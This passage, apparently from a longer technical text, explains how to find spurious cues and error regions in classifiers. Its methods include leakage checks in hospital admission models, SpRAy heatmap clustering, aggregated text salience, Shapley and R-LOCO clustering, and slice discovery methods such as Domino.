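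The developer would need to add the scan result as an input, or accept that the model can't decide such cases at the time of the order and pass them to a person. A developer who saw only a list of errors might instead collect data on more patients or try a more flexible model, but neither would supply the scan result.

A second dataset had a simpler gap, with no recorded medication for 62,776 patients. They all have the same empty list of inputs, so any model that always gives the same output for the same input must give them all the same score and label. If the label is "home", it is wrong for every patient in the group whom the hospital admitted. Training cannot help the model tell these patients apart. They also have no removal set, because they have no inputs to delete.

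Default decisions are hard to explain in general, and an empty record is an extreme case. Martens and Provost designed their method to explain why a page received a label such as "adult content". They treat explaining why a page did not receive the label as a different task, because usually the page simply lacked any of the many combinations of words that would have earned it. For a patient predicted to go home, deletion can reveal a reason only if some medication in the record was lowering the score, as ibuprofen might. If the model sends a patient home because nothing in the record points to admission, deletions may never flip the label, so a missed admission of this kind would be counted in the outcomes but have no explanation to examine.

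### A higher score from a leaking label

The team could try to fill such gaps by adding more data about each patient. When the inputs included diagnoses as well as medications, the AUC on the test set rose from 0.68 to 0.88.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of admitted patients that the model correctly flags against the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two admitted patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who went home have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the admitted patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

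A rise from 0.68 to 0.88 means that the model now ranks 88 such pairs in 100 correctly instead of 68. This is a large improvement on the test set, but the explanations led Krause and colleagues to suspect label leakage. Label leakage means that an input contains information about the answer that would not exist yet when someone needs the prediction. Hospitals often record or revise a diagnosis after they have decided to admit the patient. The model can then learn to detect admissions that have already been decided, which doesn't help a nurse who wants to know at the start of the visit whether to reserve a bed.

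The team therefore preferred the lower-scoring model. If the diagnoses do leak, the 0.88 was measured under conditions that will never occur in practice, and nobody knows how the model would perform with the diagnoses missing or incomplete. The lower figure is closer to what the hospital could expect. As with the newsgroup posts, the test set can't reveal the problem because it has the same flaw as the training data.

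The explanations are grounds for suspecting a leak, but they don't prove one. Comparing when each diagnosis entered the record with when the doctor decided to admit the patient would settle the question. The medication orders need the same check, because a doctor who has already decided to admit a patient with a serious infection may order vancomycin as part of the admission. In that case, the strong association in that group would partly be a leak too.

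A more recent study shows how much a leak through diagnoses can inflate a score. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict which hospital patients would die during their stay, using only the diagnosis codes from that stay. The hospital finalises these codes only after discharge. On 422,534 admissions, split into training and test data, all three models reached an AUC of at least 0.97, higher than published models that also used many other kinds of data from the same hospital's records.

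The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care, which often enter the record when death is near or has already occurred. Other leaks are harder to recognise. The 17th most important code for one of the models was a superficial injury to the cornea, which a person reading one explanation would probably have dismissed as noise. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code signals a low risk of death.

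The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that had built prediction models on this hospital's data, and 92 of them predicted something that happened during the same stay. Of those, 37 (40 percent) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs, although the data's documentation warns against it. They recommend choosing the moment of prediction in advance and then checking, for every input, whether the computer system had stored it by that moment. Even a flag that marks a condition as "present on admission" fails this test, because coders add it afterwards.

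A high AUC alone is not a sign of leakage. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.894 on the same kind of task, using information from the nurse's first assessment and the patient's earlier visits. The model was trained on visits up to the end of 2023 and tested on 46,912 visits to six New York emergency departments in September and October 2024. At a threshold of 0.30, it predicted correctly for 85.4 percent of the patients, compared with 81.6 percent for the nurses who had just assessed them. The 2026 review *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* lists five studies of admission or similar outcomes, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.93.

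By current standards, 0.88 would be an unremarkable score for a model without data leakage, and 0.68 would be poor. The 2017 team had a good reason to reject the diagnoses it had, but medication orders alone were a weak basis for the prediction. Diagnoses from earlier, completed visits could have been a legitimate substitute.

### Where the method stops working

The removal algorithm suits data in which each feature is either present or absent and most are absent, such as a patient's medication list. Only the medications on the list need testing, and deleting one has an obvious meaning, which isn't true of deleting a patient's age or blood pressure.

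*AdViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2021) adapted the search to numerical and categorical features. It divides each numerical feature into bins, then greedily moves values between bins or categories until the label changes. The user can limit how many features change and how far. The result is a change that would flip the decision, such as a higher income, instead of a piece of evidence whose absence would flip it. The display shows these changes as arrows for two chosen groups side by side, such as correct and incorrect approvals.

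In a demonstration on home credit applications, Gomez and colleagues compared applicants the model correctly predicted would repay on time with those it wrongly predicted would. The two groups looked almost identical. The clearest difference was in an external credit rating. More than half of the correct cases had ratings between 80 and 82, compared with fewer than a fifth of the wrong ones. Nearly all the changes that would flip a decision involved the average age of the applicant's accounts, which an applicant can't quickly improve. The tool's developers found this themselves and did not test whether other people would.

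The workflow of Krause and colleagues also handles only two classes, although Martens and Provost define removal sets for any number of classes. With three classes, deleting the same medication might change one patient's prediction from "intensive care" to "ordinary ward" and another's from "intensive care" to "home". The two patients would share a removal set without having the same explanation in any useful sense, and a single odds ratio would no longer describe the group.

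Running time grows with the length of the record. A patient with 20 medications, three of which must be removed, needs 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 runs of the model before the clean-up. A web page with 500 different words, 12 of which must be removed, needs 5,934 runs. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) compares the search of Martens and Provost with removal sets derived from LIME and SHAP. The search was generally fast, but for some inputs in some datasets it took much longer than usual. It seemed to be the best choice for inputs with few active features, which describes most medication lists.

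Exact matching is the limitation that most affects the diagnosis of the classifier. The sets {vancomycin} and {vancomycin, piperacillin} count as different explanations, although a clinician would read both as "treated for a serious infection". Two brands of the same painkiller would also produce two groups unless someone had merged them in the data.

When groups split, each smaller group has too little evidence to use. If each explanation had included one of 37 extra medications, the 185 vancomycin patients might have been split into 37 groups of five. In a group with four of five patients admitted, the odds ratio would be about 10, with an interval from 1.1 to 91. With three of five admitted, the interval would run from 0.6 to 23, which includes 1, so the signal would be lost. Anyone reading the list line by line would miss the overall admission rate of 74 percent, which is striking in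 a single group of 185.

Explanations of medication records are more likely to match exactly because one or two drugs are often enough to decide the label. Martens and Provost report that explanations of web pages often contain about a dozen words, and that the words vary enormously from page to page. Even the 2,000 words that a linear model weighted most heavily were not enough to explain half of its decisions. Hardly any two pages would have identical explanations, so an analyst would have to group similar ones instead.

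## How can thousands of local explanations be clustered and summarised?

The simplest summary of many similar explanations is their average. This works if the model uses a feature in the same way for every input, but otherwise the average can hide differences that matter for debugging. Suppose the word "invoice" adds 1 to a spam filter's score in messages from strangers and subtracts 1 in messages from known contacts, and each kind makes up half of the mail. Averaging hides these two groups. The mean contribution is 0, as if the filter ignored the word, and the mean absolute contribution is 1, as if the word added 1 to the score in every message.

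A histogram would show two peaks, at −1 and +1, but it describes only one feature. Suppose "payment" also adds 1 in half of the messages and subtracts 1 in the rest. The two words might always push in the same direction or always in opposite directions, and their histograms would look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to treat each explanation as a list of numbers and compare whole lists. Clustering algorithms do this by grouping lists that are close together.

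Average heatmaps have a similar weakness, because a cue that moves from picture to picture would blur into the background. The source tag stands out in the average heatmap that Lapuschkin and colleagues computed for their horse detector only because the tag is nearly always at the bottom of the picture.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to find the different strategies that a classifier uses for one class of images. It has five steps:

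1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. The researchers divided each one into a 20 × 20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell, which left 400 numbers per image.
3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images. The result is a similarity graph.
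4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph and look for a sudden jump between them, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
5. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and look at examples from each. A two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps near each other helps with this visual check.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The entry wᵢⱼ of W is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D lists each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. A number λ is an eigenvalue of L if some list of values v, one per heatmap and not all zero, satisfies Lv = λv. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph.

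Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links between all members of a group and none between the groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second correctly indicates two clusters. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero because all six heatmaps are now connected, but the jump is still after the second. The list v for 0.44 is roughly (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), and its signs separate the two groups. SpRAy uses a normalised version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

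Real heatmaps rarely fall into such neat groups. In a simulation with four groups of points, the eigengap was clear when the groups were far apart and still visible when they overlapped slightly, but it disappeared when they overlapped a lot. A classifier may therefore have more than one strategy even when there is no eigengap.

### The source tag and the padding

The horse detector was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on its heatmaps for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. For "horse", they found four clusters:

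- a horse with a rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in landscape photographs

The tag is a small copyright notice from an online picture library, and it appears in about a fifth of the horse images. The second and fourth clusters show the same strategy. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so the same cue in a different place can produce a separate cluster.

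To test whether the tag mattered, the researchers edited it out of a horse photograph that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Across the test set, the classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones.

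People had already found the tag by reading individual heatmaps, so SpRAy confirmed a known fault. It also found a new fault, in how a neural network recognised the class "aeroplane". The network accepted only square images, so the developers had filled the space above and below each wide photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. When the photograph shows an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth blue strips. SpRAy separated a small cluster of aeroplane images in which the strips had high relevance. The researchers had missed this fault when they read heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

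They tested the padding cue by making the images square in other ways. Mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, or filling the space with random colours or noise all lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did. Strips of a suitable plain colour also raised the "aeroplane" scores of pictures without aeroplanes. This effect was stronger in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which need strips at the top and bottom, than in the about 900 portrait ones, which need them at the sides.

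The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so this was a minor fault compared with the horse tag. But it shows why it is useful to cluster the heatmaps rather than the pictures. When the researchers clustered the aeroplane photographs directly, they got one group in the air and one on the ground, which did not reveal the padding. The horse photographs formed a single group, which did not reveal the tag either.

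### Ranking a thousand classes

An analyst can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but the standard ImageNet collection has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes. They cluster the heatmaps of a class in several ways and compute a separability R for each clustering. R is high if the centres of the clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. The score of the class is the average over all m clusterings:

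τ = (1/m) · Σ R(Cᵢ).

They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of ten networks, they coloured 20 percent of the training images of one digit. They then coloured every validation image, so a network that relied on colour should label them all as that digit. The score was high for six networks. Five of these got less than 30 percent of the coloured images right, compared with 98 to 99 percent of the normal ones. The sixth, for the digit 1, was less easily confused. SpRAy missed the fault in the network for the digit 8, where the score was near zero although colour often misled the network.

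On ImageNet, they examined VGG-16, a network from 2014, and judged by eye which classes contained a suspicious cue. They inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 others chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of such a cue. In the other two groups, the ranking was hardly better than chance, and some classes in the bottom 20 had suspicious cues. An analyst who starts at the top of the list will therefore find faults quickly, but can't assume that the remaining classes have none.

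| Class | What images in a prominent cluster share |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle, or a Latin-script watermark in the corner |
| Stole | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Laptop | The lid of one computer-drawn laptop, with different pictures printed on it |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | A man's upper body |

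The most distinct cluster isn't always the faulty one. For the swimming trunks, the two clusters that contributed most to the separability contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the upper bodies came third out of 32. The upper bodies also separated best when Anders and colleagues used attributions for an intermediate layer of the network instead of the pixels, whereas the laptop lids separated best at the pixels. This makes sense, because the lids are always in the same position, while the position of the bodies varies. Someone who clusters only pixel heatmaps will tend to find watermarks and borders and miss cues that change position between images.

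Cues with high relevance didn't always have a large effect on predictions. Anders and colleagues pasted some of the cues they had found into every validation image. A jigsaw pattern from the class "jigsaw puzzle" sharply reduced accuracy, but a watermark from the garbage truck images made little difference. The watermark might still help the network recognise garbage trucks without being strong enough to override the evidence for another object. Testing this would require removing the watermark from the garbage truck images.

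They also studied skin images, where a similar fault could harm patients. In the ISIC 2019 collection, brightly coloured plasters appear only next to harmless moles. People already knew about the plasters, so the study tested how to suppress a cue rather than how to find one. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16 on the collection to 82 percent accuracy and computed a concept vector for "coloured plaster" in one of its layers. When they added this vector to the embeddings of all images, the average probability of "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and the true class's fell from 0.97 to 0.11. A plaster beside a melanoma could plausibly shift the prediction towards "harmless mole" in the same way.

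Removing the plaster direction from the network brought the probabilities almost back to their original values. This was partly guaranteed, because the researchers removed the same vector they had added. The heatmaps of unaltered photographs are better evidence. After the correction, the plasters had much less relevance and the moles had more.

A simpler method, looking for unusual embeddings among the images of a class, isn't always enough. Anders and colleagues tested it by putting a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another collection. A standard outlier test on the embeddings found these pictures hardly better than chance, because a real aeroplane with a patch still has an embedding typical of aeroplanes. The test worked perfectly when the pictures with patches showed other objects and were falsely labelled "aeroplane".

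### Grouping texts by their important words

Texts have different lengths and no fixed grid, so their attributions can't be compared position by position. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, represent each text as a vector that holds, for every word in the model's vocabulary, the word's highest attribution anywhere in the text. They set all but the five largest entries to zero, scale the vector to length 1, and cluster the vectors with the standard k-means algorithm. Each word's attribution is the size of the gradient at its embedding, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in that embedding. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model.

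The first test used film reviews with a planted shortcut. Whenever two made-up words occurred together, they determined the label, regardless of the rest of the review. Clustering the attributions produced a cluster containing exactly the 227 planted test examples that the model assigned to one class. But clustering BERT's own embeddings worked equally well, so this test was too easy to show that attributions are needed.

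The difference appeared on the IMDB collection of film reviews. The researchers divided 2,500 reviews that the model had labelled negative into five clusters. The most important terms in one cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Its reviews contained ratings such as "4 / 10", which reveal the sentiment. The table shows how well the purest cluster from each method matched the 245 reviews with a rating.

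| What was clustered | Share of the cluster with a rating | Share of all ratings found |
|---|---|---|
| Most important words | 98% | 50% |
| BERT's embedding of the whole review | 12% | 58% |
| Average embedding of the words | 16% | 13% |
| Words weighted by their association with the predicted class | 12% | 19% |

The missing half of the reviews with ratings mostly had one digit or none among their five most important words, so they were scattered over the other clusters. Cluster size is therefore a poor estimate of how many inputs contain a cue. The attribution method also made a large difference, and the clustering did poorly at this task when Integrated Gradients replaced the simple gradient.

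A model that uses the rating in a film review will usually be right, even on new reviews from the same site, because a reviewer who writes "4 / 10" almost certainly disliked the film. Relying on ratings becomes a problem if the model has to judge reviews without them, or if someone uses the test score as evidence that it understands opinions in prose. At least 12 percent of the IMDB reviews contain such a rating, enough to affect the score.

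For a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia, Ebert and colleagues averaged the lists over all toxic training examples and kept the ten terms with the highest averages. Averaging is less risky here because gradient sizes are never negative, so they can't cancel out. The researchers then inserted each term at a random place in 10,000 harmless comments and, separately, masked it in toxic ones.

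| Source of the terms | Average rise in toxic probability when inserted | Average fall when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated attributions | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Strongest statistical association with the toxic label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| An existing list of identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The attributions were better than word statistics at identifying the terms that most influenced the model. A visual map of the same data also showed a tight cluster of harmless comments that began with "redirect talk:". These comments were automatically generated and made up more than 1 percent of the test set. They are easy to classify and are a poor test of how well the model separates toxic from harmless language.

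The lists can also help explain individual errors. Ebert and colleagues sampled 200 misclassified comments and found 28 of the mistakes surprising. For each of these, they looked up the training examples with the most similar lists. For example, the model had labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic, and the most similar training examples were mostly insults containing "pee". They found a plausible reason for 22 of the 28 mistakes this way, compared with six using BERT's embeddings and 20 using the word statistics. The researchers judged plausibility themselves, so the difference between 22 and 20 doesn't mean much.

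A list of words has no order, so this method can't detect when a model's output depends on the position of a word, the length of a text, or the difference between "not good, just long" and "not long, just good".

### Clustering Shapley values

Attributions are easier to cluster for tabular data because every input has the same columns. Clustering them also avoids a common problem with clustering the raw data, which is that features such as age in years and income in dollars have no natural common scale. Shapley values measure every feature's contribution in the units of the model's output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) called this approach supervised clustering and applied it to 2,000 people in US census data, finding distinct subgroups whose predicted incomes had similar explanations.

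*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) gives an example much like the invoices. In simulated data, one class contained inputs with a positive first feature and a negative second one, as well as inputs with the signs reversed. Clustering the Shapley values separated these two subgroups. In another simulation, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found two clusters that received similar predictions for different reasons. The subgroups in both simulations were known in advance, but an analyst working with real data has no known subgroups to check the clusters against.

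These clusters describe how the model reaches its output, but they can mix correct predictions with errors. To get groups that reflect errors, one can instead attribute the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The calculation is the same as for ordinary Shapley values, except that v(S) is the loss when only the features in S are present.

The two-feature spam filter from the beginning, which scores 0.9 with both features, 0.8 with only the footer, 0.2 with only "prize" and 0 with neither, illustrates the difference. Suppose that two messages contain both features, but one is spam (y = 1) and the other is a legitimate message that someone forwarded from the archive (y = 0). With the squared error (y − f)² as the loss, the Shapley values are:

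| | "prize" | Footer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score, either message | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Contribution to the loss, spam message | −0.195 | −0.795 | −0.99 |
| Contribution to the loss, legitimate message | 0.105 | 0.705 | 0.81 |

Clustering the messages by contributions to the score would group both together, while clustering by contributions to the loss would separate them. The positive values in the last row show that the footer caused most of the error. A cluster of such messages would be a failure region with a suspected cause.

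*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) clustered inputs by how their features contributed to the loss, and found that a few clusters explained a large fraction of the variance in the loss. This is partly guaranteed, because the contributions add up to the loss (apart from a constant), so inputs with similar contributions must have similar losses. The result shows that the clusters are compact, but not that a person could recognise what their members have in common. The method also needs true labels, so it can't be used on unlabelled inputs.

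### Averages within regions

Clustering Shapley values can only be as good as the Shapley values themselves. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show how these can go wrong even when the calculation is exact and the features are independent. Their simplest example has six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

f = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and f = X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0.

If X₆ is negative, X₃ and X₄ have no effect on the output. But they still get credit, because the Shapley calculation also includes cases in which X₆ is "absent" and averages over both halves of the formula.

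Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures importance by leaving features out. For each feature j, one trains a second model without it and records how much worse the prediction for each input becomes:

Δⱼ(x, y) = V(f(x), y) − V(f₋ⱼ(x), y),

where V is a score that is higher for better predictions and f₋ⱼ is the model without feature j. Each input now has a list of importances (Δ₁, …, Δₚ). R-LOCO clusters these lists and uses the average list of a cluster as the explanation for all its members. The objective is to find regions in which every Δⱼ varies as little as possible, so that the average is a fair description of each member. A new input joins the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features.

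In the example, the average importances are (⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅓) when X₆ is negative and (0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓) when it is positive. The two groups are easy to separate by importance because these averages differ in four features. Their average raw inputs differ only in X₆, and the other features add noise.

The researchers checked how often each method ranked the features that were really active at the top, leaving aside the feature that switches between formulas:

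| Method | Simple formula above | With squares and roots | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One average for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

These formulas consist of separate regions, the structure R-LOCO is designed to find, so the test favours it. On real data, the researchers masked the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the model's performance fell. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On California housing data, it did best for the top three features, and another regional method was slightly better for the rest. Averaging Shapley values within clusters was no better than plain Shapley values on the diabetes data, which Amoukou and Brunel take as a sign that Shapley values contain too little information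 to find the regions.

The number of clusters hardly mattered for the simple formula, where R-LOCO found between 96 and 98 percent of the active features with 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. For the formula with interactions, which has four regions, it found the fewest with two clusters (57 percent) and the most with 20 (64 percent). Too many clusters usually do less harm than too few, as long as each has enough members, because splitting a region barely changes its average, while merging two regions mixes their averages.

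R-LOCO has a similar cancellation problem. For example, if f = X₂ when X₁ ≥ 0 and f = −X₂ otherwise, X₂ has opposite effects in the two halves. If importance is the squared change in the output, both features have an importance of X₂² in both halves, so no clustering algorithm can separate the halves. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change to the list, which does separate them. R-LOCO can also overlook features that contain the same information, because a new model trained without one will use the other. Both then look unimportant, like the two antibiotics in the hospital example.

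To describe a region in words, the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict which cluster an input belongs to. In the simple example, the tree correctly split first on whether X₆ is positive. When they clustered the raw inputs instead, the tree split first on irrelevant features.

### A few local models in place of hundreds

ExplainReduce, the method with which Seppäläinen and colleagues pick a few local models to stand in for all of them, doesn't need a measure of distance between explanations. Every input belongs to whichever of the chosen models best reproduces the classifier's output for it. The method can use one of three objectives to choose the set S. The first is coverage, the share of inputs that S covers to within the tolerance ε:

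C(S) = (1/n) · #{ j : minᵢ ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ ε }.

Here gᵢ is a local model in S, f is the classifier, and ℓ measures the difference between their outputs. The average loss uses the size of the smallest difference instead of a yes-or-no test:

L(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ minᵢ ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)).

The balanced objective combines them, with L₀ for the loss at the start and λ usually set to 0.5:

U(S) = λ · C(S) + (1 − λ) · (L₀ − L(S)) / L₀.

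Coverage and average loss can favour different models. Suppose the summary has room for only one model, and ε is 0.1. Model A has differences of 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.9 on four inputs, while model B has 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. A covers three inputs and B covers two, but B's average loss is 0.10 and A's is 0.29. For debugging, coverage has the advantage of identifying the inputs that no local model explains. An analyst should look at these separately instead of assuming that the summary applies to them.

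On 12 datasets, the balanced objective gave the best compromise overall. About five models came close to the full set of 500 and sometimes beat it, so keeping more made little difference. Explaining a random sample of 500 inputs was also enough, which saves a lot of time with slow methods such as LIME.

In one case, Seppäläinen and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts whether a spray of particles in a simulated collision came from a quark or a gluon. They reduced 500 local models to four, whose coefficients agreed with physical theory. For example, wide sprays counted as evidence for a gluon. With four formulas instead of 500, a physicist can check them all for mistakes in an afternoon.

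On census data, ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick and two other ways of combining explanations. It took seconds, like submodular pick, while the other two took hundreds or thousands of seconds. But a single linear formula imitated the classifier better on new inputs than even the full set of local models did, although it was accurate to within the tolerance for only about 60 percent of inputs. This is probably because ExplainReduce can't use the classifier's output to choose a local model for a new input, so it uses the model of the nearest known input, which may be the wrong one. Inputs that share a local model may also be far apart, so they may be hard to describe as a group.

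### Is the cluster real?

Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data has none. If a feature's attributions follow a single bell curve, k-means with two clusters will cut the curve in the middle, and this split will account for 2/π, or 64 percent, of the variance. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two strategies. SpRAy looks for eigengaps, which are more informative because it can fail to find one.

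A quick check is to shuffle each feature's attributions separately across the inputs and cluster again. This keeps each feature's histogram the same but breaks up the combinations of features. If the clusters are just as distinct afterwards, they don't reflect features that the model uses together. An analyst can also repeat the clustering on each half of the data, with a different number of clusters, or with a second attribution method. The film ratings pattern was real but would have failed the last check with Integrated Gradients, so a failure is a reason to investigate the cluster further, not to discard it.

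Once a cluster seems stable, someone has to decide what its members share, then change the inputs to test whether the model relies on it, as with the horse tag and the padding. Whether the model should rely on that cue depends on the task. Hurdles, which formed their own cluster in the horse photographs, would be a reasonable clue for sorting pictures of sports events but a bad one for finding horses in a field.

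The analyst should also count the errors in each cluster, but a classifier can rely on a spurious feature even in a cluster with few errors. The horse detector did better on photographs with the tag than on those without it, so a list of clusters sorted from highest to lowest error rate would put the tag's cluster near the bottom.

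## How are regions of concentrated error found and explained?

An analyst who clusters explanations first learns how a model reaches its answers, then counts the errors in each cluster. Slice discovery methods instead start from the inputs the model got wrong, look for groups where these errors are concentrated, and then search for words or pictures that describe each group. They can miss spurious features like the source tag in the horse photographs, but they show developers directly where a model fails, often without computing any attributions.

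### Decision trees that isolate the errors

A decision tree can quickly find failure regions in a table of patients or loans. It tries each column and splits the data at the point that best separates errors from correct predictions. Photographs have no such columns, so in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021), Singla, Nushi and colleagues used features from a second network as the columns.

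The second network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with robust training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images themselves. Robust training lowers the average of

max loss(h(x′), y), over all x′ within a distance of 3 from the image x,

so the network h learns from the most damaging small change to each image. Networks trained in this way tend to have internal features that people can recognise in pictures. The last layer before the output gives 2,048 numbers per image, and these served as the missing columns. The procedure has five steps:

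1. Collect all images with a given true label, to study misses, or all images with a given predicted label, to study false alarms.
2. Mark each image as right or wrong for the classifier under inspection.
3. Keep the 20 features with the most mutual information about that mark, which means the features that best reduce the uncertainty about whether an image is an error.
4. Fit a decision tree with at most three levels to predict the mark.
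5. Report the leaves that have a much higher error rate than the whole collection and also contain a fair share of its errors.

An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85 percent of the purses in ImageNet. The tree split the purses on feature 1456. Images with a value below 0.3641 had an error rate of 41.79 percent and accounted for 64 percent of all the errors. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the counts are roughly as follows:

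| Purses | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value of feature 1456 | 615 | 257 | 42% |
| High value | 685 | 144 | 21% |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 31% |

Singla and colleagues rank leaves by their error rate multiplied by their share of the errors. This gives 0.42 × 0.64 = 0.27 for the first row and 0.08 for the second. A leaf with only ten purses, all misclassified, would score about 0.02, so regions with too few errors to be worth a developer's time rank low.

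To show what a feature means, the method displays the six images with the highest values for that feature. Each comes with a heatmap and a "feature attack", a copy of the image that an optimiser has altered to raise the value further. For feature 1456, these displays pointed to the buckle. The attack helps when heatmaps are ambiguous. One feature's heatmaps marked the body of one monkey, the tail of another and the face of a third, but the attacks amplified limbs and tails.

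People understood most of the displays. Crowd workers saw 1,200 of them, and more than 800 features had average ratings above 3 for both how easy they were to describe and how confident the workers felt. In a separate study, 10 of 14 machine learning practitioners could describe the features in both groups they examined. The other four had trouble partly because some features stood for two things at once, such as sky and wires.

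Such regions are common. With three-level trees, at least 60 percent of the 1,000 classes had a leaf that held more than a fifth of the errors and had an error rate more than 10 points above average.

The classifier may not rely on buckles. The feature belongs to the robust network, and Singla and colleagues point out that such features describe the data and may play no part in the inspected model. Purses without buckles may also be softer or plainer, and any of these differences could cause the errors. Editing the buckles out of correctly classified photographs would test whether their absence does. The error rates come from the classifier's training images, because the validation set has only 50 images per class. They are probably higher on new photographs.

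### Domino: grouping errors and naming the groups

A tree splits on one feature at a time, and a person has to name each feature. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for groups in a whole embedding and names them automatically. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) had searched for regions of poor performance in the inspected classifier's final hidden layer. Domino instead uses an embedding from CLIP or a similar model, which places images and phrases in the same space.

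Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each input comes from one of several groups and estimates the groups and their members together. Each group Sⱼ has its own distribution of embeddings z, true labels y and predictions ŷ. The fit maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]ᵞ.

The exponent γ sets how much weight a shared type of error gets relative to visual similarity. Suppose a classifier misses a collapsed lung in an X-ray that could belong to either of two groups of the same size, both containing only collapsed lungs. The classifier misses 10 percent of the cases in group A and 80 percent in group B, but the X-ray's embedding is 20 times as likely in group A. The odds that the X-ray belongs to group A are then 20 to 8ᵞ, which is 20 to 1 if γ is 0, 20 to 8 if γ is 1, and 20 to 64 if γ is 2. The X-ray therefore moves to group B when γ is 2. If γ is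 too large, the members of a group may have nothing in common except the error.

To name a group, Domino compares its average embedding with thousands of phrases. It first subtracts the average for the group's most common class, then picks the phrase t with the largest value of

z(t) · (z̄(group) − z̄(class)).

Without the subtraction, the highest-scoring word would usually be the name of the class. Suppose an embedding has one direction for "waterbird" and one for "forest", and a group of missed waterbirds averages (0.8, 0.6) while all waterbirds average (0.8, 0.1). The group's average scores "waterbird" higher, at 0.8 against 0.6. Subtracting the average for all waterbirds leaves (0, 0.5), so "forest" scores higher.

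Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one known failure region that was rare in the training data, lacked a feature that usually went with the label, or had many wrong labels. They measured success by precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belong to the known region. Domino identified the known region in 36 percent of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

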